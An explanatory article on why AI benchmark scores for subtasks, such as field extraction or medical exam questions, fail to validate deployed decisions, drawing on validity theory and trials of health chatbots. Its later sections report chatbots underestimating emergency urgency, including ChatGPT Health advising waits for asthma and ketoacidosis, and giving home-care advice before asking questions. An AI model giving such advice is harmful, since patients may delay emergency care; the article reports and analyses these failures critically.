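# When AI benchmarks measure a subtask instead of the deployed decision

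## What a benchmark score measures and what a decision needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets anyone compare one system with another. Researchers use benchmarks to track progress, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. Most benchmarks cover a subtask, which is one step of a larger process, such as classifying an image or answering an exam question. Component accuracy is how often a system gets that step right when it is tested alone. People outside the laboratory mostly encounter the deployed decision, which is the action that a person, a machine or both take in real use based on the system's output, such as sending a patient to hospital or braking a car.

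Modern benchmarking dates from the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, revised August 2026), traces it to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The agency had funded researchers who promised to solve translation or object recognition within a few years and came nowhere near it. To tell whether its funding had produced progress, the agency began to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and score the results on data that the builders had not seen. A hospital or an insurer that relies on the same kind of score must instead decide whether to act on a system's output for a particular patient or customer.

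### Ninety-nine percent of the fields

A hypothetical insurer buys software to read claim forms. Each form has 20 fields, such as name, policy number, date of the loss and amount claimed. The vendor has tested the software on thousands of forms and found that it gets each field right 99% of the time. The insurer's computer pays or refuses each claim based on the extracted fields. Reading a field is the subtask, 99% is the component accuracy, and paying or refusing a claim is the deployed decision.

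If errors strike the fields independently, the chance that all 20 come out right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.818

So about 82% of claims go through without a misread field. In a batch of 1,000 claims, the software misreads about 200 fields. About 165 claims have one error and about 17 have two or more. For 99% of claims to go through without an error, the software would have to read about 99.95% of fields correctly, misreading one in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

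Real paperwork breaks the independence assumption, though, because whatever makes one field hard to read (faint ink, a crumpled page, a photograph taken at an angle) usually makes its neighbours hard to read as well. If every error falls on a different claim, 200 errors affect 200 claims and 80% of claims are clean. If errors always occur together, 1% of claims have every field wrong and the other 99% are perfect. The vendor's figure of 99% per field is consistent with both extremes and everything in between.

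An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that 4% of claims arrive as poor scans, on which the software misreads one field in five, and that it misreads one field in 480 on the others. Average accuracy is still 99%, but now 92% of claims are clean. If the insurer can recognise the poor scans and hand them to a careful clerk, the share of clean claims rises to about 96%. If it cannot, customers who send poor scans will have only about 1% of their claims go through without an error. Errors can also repeat from one claim to the next. On a redesigned form, the software might mistake the policy's start date for the date of the loss every time, and the insurer would then refuse a whole run of claims for the same wrong reason.

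Many errors, such as a misspelt street name, have no bearing on whether to pay a claim. If only five of the 20 fields matter to the decision, and the software reads each with 99% accuracy, it reads all five correctly on 0.99^5, or about 95%, of claims. Some of the remaining misreadings will not change the outcome either. For example, a date that is wrong by one day matters only if the policy began or lapsed around then. The figure of 82% therefore understates how often the software reads a claim well enough for the decision. But if the vendor reported only a 99% average over all fields, the software could be perfect on the 15 harmless fields and right 96% of the time on each of the five that matter. It would then read all five correctly on only 0.96^5, or about 82%, of claims, and every error would be in a field that can affect the decision.

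Reading every field correctly does not guarantee a sound decision either. An insurer might refuse claims filed more than 30 days after the loss, even though the policy makes an exception for customers who were in hospital. If the proof is in a letter stapled behind the form, and none of the 20 fields covers that letter, software with perfect field accuracy would still produce a wrongful refusal. The error rate of the decisions can therefore be well below or well above the share of misread claims, and field accuracy alone is not enough to determine which. That requires an end-to-end evaluation, which scores the final decision or its outcome with all the steps and people in place.

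### Constructs, and what tests leave out

Psychologists have argued for decades about the gap between what a test measures and what a decision needs. Validity theory, the study of what conclusions and actions a test score can justify, developed around tests of people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), one of its founding texts, notes that a tester can sometimes check scores against an outside criterion. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something on the job that the employer does care about. Sometimes the tester can instead define a universe of tasks and sample from it. Often neither approach is enough, because no criterion or list of tasks fully captures the quality being tested.

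That quality is then a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl describe as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety, numerical ability and clinical judgment are all constructs. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed to define it through a nomological network, a web of lawful relations that tie the construct to observable things and to other constructs. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if somebody calls the test a measure of proneness to anxiety, somebody else could argue that it measures academic ambition. The two interpretations lead to different expectations about what else the scores should correlate with, so further studies can favour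 one over the other. Such studies give an interpretation a degree of support, which later results may raise or lower.

They also recommended examining the mistakes people make. If students fail a mathematics test largely because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't imply that they are weak at mathematics. There is a decent criterion for whether the insurer's software "reads the fields correctly", since a clerk can check the form. "Handles claims competently" is a construct, and the vendor's test falls far short of measuring it.

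The most useful terms for that shortfall come from the psychologist Samuel Messick of Educational Testing Service, whose 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* named two threats that he thought operate in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it.

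Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates underrepresentation with a benchmark of "coding ability" that only tests completing Python functions and omits debugging, system design and code review. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site that the top-scoring models had seen in training. Its scores would be stable from run to run and pass every internal check, but they would measure memory for particular solutions. Repeating the test or adding similar items would make the scores more precise without correcting what they measure.

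Messick pointed out that in an ordinary total score, good performance on some algebra skills makes up for poor performance on others, so the total is a poor way to place students if the course requires all of the skills. The insurer's average has the same defect, because perfect reading of street names offsets errors in the amount claimed.

### From a score to an action

Messick came to treat the meaning of a score and its use as one problem. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) still held that whether a test is an adequate measure is a scientific question, while whether a proposed use is appropriate is an ethical question that depends on the likely social consequences. In *Meaning and Values in Test Validation*, Messick (1988; published as a journal article in 1989) held that the appropriateness, meaningfulness and usefulness of inferences from scores are inseparable,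 and that a theory of validity must include the consequences of use as well as the evidence for an interpretation.

This demand is ambitious and left practitioners unsure where to start. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offered a more workable procedure, in which whoever wants to use a score first writes down a use argument, the chain of inferences from the score to the proposed action, and then looks for evidence for and against each link. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, summarizes the links as scoring the answers, generalization, extrapolation and, finally, a decision rule. Bigger claims need more support, and Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, make the same point for AI with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its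 results are reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

Kane concludes that rejecting a use of a score does not prove the underlying interpretation wrong, and that evidence for the interpretation does not validate the use. The insurer may be right that its software reads 99% of fields correctly, but it still has to make the entire case for its payment rule.

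Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning. They distinguish five inferences that people draw from benchmark scores and list sufficient conditions for each, though weaker conditions may be enough in a particular case. The last column of the table applies each inference to the insurer.

| Inference | The step it takes | Conditions | For the claims software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | From the score on the test items to the expected score on more items of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model; the items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them | It will read 99% of fields on further forms like the vendor's |
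| Extrapolation | From one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about other metrics | It will do as well on other collections of claim forms |
| Conceptualization | From benchmarks to the task in general | The test problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects success at it | It is good at reading claim documents |
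| Predictability | From the best score that a set of models reaches to the best score possible | The models are diverse and the dataset is large; the data include the relevant features | No software could read these forms better |
| Decision | From performance on the task to a rule for acting | The rule reflects utility, is fair across subgroups and has no negative systemic effects | Pay or refuse according to the extracted fields |

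Generalization is the inference that machine learning handles best, because it reduces to a problem in statistics. Write f for the model, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its correct answer and ℓ for a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. A benchmark with n items yields the empirical error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which serves as an estimate of the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over endless fresh items from the same source. Under the conditions in the table, the law of large numbers brings the two together as n grows.

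Even the next steps are unreliable. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the leading benchmark in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although the ranking of the models held. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, while roughly a fifth of the photographs could plausibly carry several. To compensate, the official metric accepts an answer if the official label is among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore earn full marks, whereas five sensible guesses that miss the official label earn nothing. This is a weakness in the conceptualization inference, and adding more photographs would not fix it.

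A deployer often doesn't need to infer from benchmark scores how predictable an outcome is, because knowing whether better software is possible does not settle whether to rely on the software at hand. Freiesleben and Zezulka study this inference through the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 submitted models predicted outcomes such as school grades and material hardship for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. These low scores may partly reflect the data, which covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features for each, and lacked influences that later interviews turned up, so they don't establish that lives are inherently unpredictable.

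An insurer, a hospital or an army cannot do without the decision inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka take its three conditions from Kane. First, the decision rule must reflect the utilities of a course of action, meaning how good or bad its possible results are for the intended goal. Second, the rule must be fair across the relevant subgroups. Third, applying it must not produce undesirable systemic effects compared with alternative rules. All three conditions require a sound interpretation of the score, but that interpretation does not satisfy any of them by itself.

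For the insurer, utility means weighing wrongful payments and wrongful refusals differently, because a wrongful payment may cost the company a few hundred dollars, while a wrongful refusal may leave a family with a hole in the roof. One rule might let the computer both pay and refuse claims, while another might let it pay claims but have a clerk check the papers before any refusal. The two rules lead to different amounts of harm even though field accuracy is the same under both.

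The poor scans also raise a fairness problem. If the customers who fill in forms by hand are mostly old, or mostly poor, then most of the 4% of claims with frequent errors are theirs, and the overall average hides this. Systemic effects take longer to appear. Repair shops may learn which amounts go through without a check and bill accordingly, and clerks who no longer read ordinary claims may get worse at spotting odd ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a school test that changes what teachers teach.

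The value of a medical test can depend on how it is used. *Consequences Validity Evidence*, an article on educational assessment, compares tests with mammograms. It cites evidence that mammograms are harder to interpret in younger women and that false alarms lead to needless biopsies and distress. Most experts still agreed that annual screening benefits women aged 50 to 74, because it reduces the harm from breast cancer by enough to outweigh the false alarms. They were judging a policy of screening particular people at a particular interval, and could not have reached that conclusion from the machine's accuracy alone.

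### Does validity belong to the test or to its use?

Some theorists think this whole line of development went wrong. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Under this definition, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on whether anyone has good evidence for it or on how people use the scores.

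In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) argue against Kane and his allies that three questions should be kept separate: whether a test measures what its makers intend, which is a question of truth; whether anyone has adequate grounds for an interpretation, which is a question of evidence; and whether a use is justified, which is a question of ethics and politics. A single overall verdict would have to trade these off, but a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. IQ tests do not measure better because their use has advanced society, and measuring well does not justify using a test for a wicked purpose. Borsboom and Wijsen agree that decisions based on tests can shape a person's life, but they insist that "test validity does not depend on whether decisions are right or wrong".

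Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, takes the opposing view and defends the definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the code of practice of three American professional bodies. That definition combines interpretation and use by treating validity as how far evidence and theory support a reading of the scores for a proposed purpose.

A narrower dispute is whether bad consequences count against a test's validity. Messick's position was more careful than its reputation, because it depended on how the harm came about. If people suffer because the test left out something relevant or measured something irrelevant, the harm is evidence of invalidity. If the test described them correctly and the description had unwelcome results, the harm is a problem of social policy and doesn't make the test invalid. For Kane, negative consequences can make a use of a score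 unacceptable even when the interpretation of the score remains valid.

These views differ on the insurer's refusal of the customer who had been in hospital. Under the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, the vendor's test is valid as long as differences in reading ability produce the differences in scores, regardless of the refusal. On this view, the fault lies in the payment rule, and greater accuracy would not fix it. For Messick, much depends on what the vendor claimed. If the vendor sold the test as a measure of claims handling, the test is invalid because it left out the attached letters, as the refusal shows. If the vendor claimed only that the software reads fields, the harm comes from the insurer's policy. Kane's approach accepts the 99% score but rejects the rule built on it. Under the definition Shepard defends, the test has not been shown to be valid for paying and refusing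 claims, even if it has been for sorting the mail.

The 99% does not justify the refusals on any of these views. They differ on where the missing evidence belongs, which affects who must supply it. Under the narrow definition, a vendor can truthfully call its product validated and leave the buyer to justify everything else, but a hurried buyer may well assume that "validated" covers the decision. The broad definition requires more evidence before a product can be called validated, but a bad decision can then lead engineers to try to repair a component that works. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, one describing what validity is and the other how to argue for it, and they use Kane's. That seems the right choice for finding out how an accurate component led to a bad decision, because it separates the evaluation of the score from that of the use and identifies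 the step between them.

### What 445 benchmarks measured

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far along this chain actual benchmarks go. It reviewed benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

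Of the articles, 78.2% defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Exact matching against a stored answer was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the articles.

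About four in ten of the reviewed benchmarks reused material from earlier tests, which can carry over gaps in what those tests cover without anyone noticing. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them doesn't show how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

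These percentages are imprecise. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers only academic publications up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that companies run before a release. An article can discuss validity without its benchmark being valid, so 53.4% is a generous estimate of the share with valid benchmarks.

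The review's figures on realism bear most closely on decisions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% relied entirely on artificial ones, such as answering questions about the beliefs of characters in a made-up conversation. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review's standard of realism was also not strict. Its example of a complete real-world task is writing a correct database query from a plain-language question. In most companies, that is one step in an analyst's work, and the employer then decides what to do with the answer.

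## Chatbots that help the public interpret symptoms

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache still has to decide whether to take a painkiller, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Doctors call that choice the disposition. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Exam results seem to support this use. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini correctly answered 97.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions.

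An exam question gives the model every fact it needs, in medical language. At home, the user has to mention the symptoms that matter, and the chatbot has to suggest the right condition. The user must then recognise it among the other suggestions and choose a level of care that fits it. The use argument for a symptom chatbot depends on every one of these steps, and an exam score isn't evidence that any of them will succeed. Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues ran a randomized trial that measured several of these steps separately.

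### A trial with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key. In one scenario from Bean and colleagues, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and the key includes meningitis and subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Every scenario also contained details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

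The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing a disposition and naming the conditions behind their choice, until each group had produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

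| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

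On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. People using the models named relevant conditions far less often than the models alone, and less often than the control group. Controls had 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users succeeded, that would correspond to about 47% of controls. The differences between chatbot users and controls in choosing dispositions were small enough that they could be due to chance.

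### Where the right condition got lost

Information was first lost when participants described the scenario to the chatbot. The same models that had done so well alone now had only what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Thirty transcripts are too few to say how common this was overall, but they show how a relevant condition could fail to come up in roughly three conversations out of ten.

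The models also made mistakes. In two of the transcripts, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to call. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

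The second loss, between the chat and the participant's final answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so after about half or more of the conversations that mentioned one, the participant's answer included none. Participants had little help telling good suggestions from bad. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two users apparently trusted the model as they might trust a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

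Part of the apparent fall from 94.9% may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any condition in it matched any condition on a list merged from four doctors' lists. A model that lists five possibilities has five chances to match, while most participants wrote down one or two. The 94.9% is therefore weak evidence that a model would put the most dangerous condition first.

### The right condition is not yet the right decision

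Participants' failure to get correct answers out of the models roughly explains their errors on conditions, but it explains much less of their errors on dispositions. A participant who typed in the whole scenario and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong disposition about 44% of the time. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly in 43.0% of cases, so perfect communication would have gained them about 13 percentage points. Llama 3 alone was right in 48.8% of cases, and the gap between it and its users was small enough to be due to chance.

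The right disposition depends not only on which conditions are plausible but also on factors such as how likely the worst one is and how quickly it does harm. Meningitis and a cluster headache can both be plausible for the student at the cinema, but they call for very different responses. Participants in every group, including the controls, tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer who looked only at the 94.9% would work only on improving the conversation, and the chatbot would still often recommend the wrong level of care.

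### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They scored each model on 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the scenarios. The models mostly met the usual passing standard of 60%, but their scores on a scenario's questions were largely unrelated to how participants did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Noise probably explains some of the missing correlation, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid hemorrhage, but it cannot explain the gap between 80% and 20%.

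In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the human participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted each of the three models about each scenario ten times, and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the human participants' rates. Their results also varied little between repeats, since in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong.

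Simulated patients could still be useful if their scores were lower on the same scenarios where people's scores were lower. The researchers tested this by fitting a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario with a 10-point higher score for simulated patients also tended to have a 10-point higher score for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions and at or slightly below zero for conditions. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the uncertainty is wide (0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o's dispositions), and a moderate relationship for dispositions remains possible.

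Simulated users also differ from real people outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, which tests AI agents that deal with customers. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users wrote wordier messages than real users, made fewer grammatical errors, and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback.

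*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones, so a developer could not correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were also the least accurate substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test that relied on them could miss failures that mainly affect those speakers.

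*The Average Patient* (2026) comes closest of these studies to a medical consultation. It had 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires in the role of patients. Among respondents with the same total score, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real ones. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real person might sleep terribly and eat normally. Larger models and different prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Giving the simulator real symptom profiles helped, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* likewise found more lifelike behaviour in a simulator trained on real users' messages. But these better simulators depend on data from real people, which developers hoped to do without. Recruiting people need not be expensive. Fees for the 1,298 participants in the British trial came to about £3,000, at £2.25 each, although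 seven doctors also had to prepare the scenarios and answers.

### Do newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues write on the trial's project page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". "Still" is too strong, because they collected the data between August and October 2024 and all three models are now far behind the best. They are more careful in the article, where they expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether those models' users would benefit.

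No published trial appears to have repeated the British trial's whole design with models from 2026. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a similar comparison between a language model and a search engine, with 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as in the British trial. The Chinese trial ended in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published yet.

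The best newer evidence concerns the first loss and is encouraging. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either by asking the questions doctors learn to ask or by requiring several rounds of conversation. The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with those that participants reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Changing the chatbot's instructions was enough to produce this gain, without a more knowledgeable model. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users made of them, so it did not test the second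 loss or the choice of care.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), another trial among users of the Google Health app, found that people more often felt ready for a doctor's appointment after using a structured assistant than after using a minimally prompted chatbot. This result is useful for people who have already decided to see a doctor.

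Current chatbots may not ask enough questions unless someone tells them to. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent four scripted complaints in July 2026 to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One script began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the models were given a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the runs. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. Hua and colleagues chose the four cases to illustrate the problem, ran each once per model and condition, and involved no real patients.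 Many of the replies that gave early advice also asked sensible questions, so a patient who read to the end might have been fine.

Newer models also seem to make mistakes in judging how urgently a patient needs care. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models working alone chose the right urgency in 63.6% of cases posed like exam questions and 70.1% of cases written the way patients write. The scenarios differed from the British ones, so these figures do not measure progress since 2024. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases. However, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

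### Users with medical training

GPT-4o helped medical students a great deal, though it had done little for the British public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 students in Germany on three vignettes, or short written cases, about diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students with only books and websites. The students with GPT-4o were also right more often than the model's own suggestions, which were correct 71.6% of the time.

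The set-up removed the first loss, because the students were told to enter the complete case and to redo it if they left anything out. A patient at home has no complete case to enter. The students were also much better than the public at keeping good advice. When the model was right, they rejected its diagnosis and ended up wrong in only 8 of 73 cases. They were less good at resisting bad advice than at keeping good advice. In the case of a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, 73.5% of them had the right diagnosis before they consulted the model, which usually suggested juvenile arthritis, and only 52.9% had it afterwards. Two students asked the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and kept their original, correct answer.

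Specialists can also fail to use good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without them, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The suggestions were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on how well a clinician described the case. Clinicians corrected only 85 of the 178 initially wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. However, just one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

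The size of the benefit also depends on what the control group may use. In the kidney trial, the control group had no other resources to consult, while the British controls could use the whole internet. Bentegeac and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with a language model did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. Training does not guarantee a gain either. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot with simulated emergencies, teams of students with a language model were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer.

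*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the evidence behind an answer helps people judge it. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI assistant's answers with citations to medical literature, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected but 23 right ones abandoned.

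The citations helped physicians correct their mistakes but also contributed to new ones. When the assistant was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they did not. When the assistant was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

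## A health chatbot's advice on how urgently to seek care

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that answers users' health questions, including how soon they should see a clinician. Two days later, researchers from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing it on triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A triage test scores the advice on urgency itself, so it is much closer to the deployed decision than an exam question is. The 52% figure above for underestimated emergencies comes from this test, which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Another research group has since argued that much of this figure is due to how the Mount Sinai researchers asked for answers.

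### Sixty vignettes and 960 answers

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance. They entered each of the 960 messages in a new conversation.

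Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (0.90, where 1 is perfect). For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The other half had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
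| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. It never sent people who could have stayed at home to the emergency department, but it usually told them to book an appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the training data, but they did not test this explanation. The friend's remark mattered mainly in borderline cases, where 13.3% of answers shifted with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Nearly all of these shifts were to another acceptable level.

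### Recognizing danger and recommending action

The asthma vignette describes a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with findings, the patient's blood oxygen is 93–94% and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level during an attack suggests that the patient is tiring. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well". ChatGPT Health's explanations then offered the reassurance that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers with findings and 15 of 16 without them.

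The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. When the message included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised waiting 24–48 hours in 5 of 16 answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, so the correct diagnosis should have been enough for the model to advise emergency care. In the asthma case, no single fact established the emergency, and the model gave too much weight to the reassuring signs.

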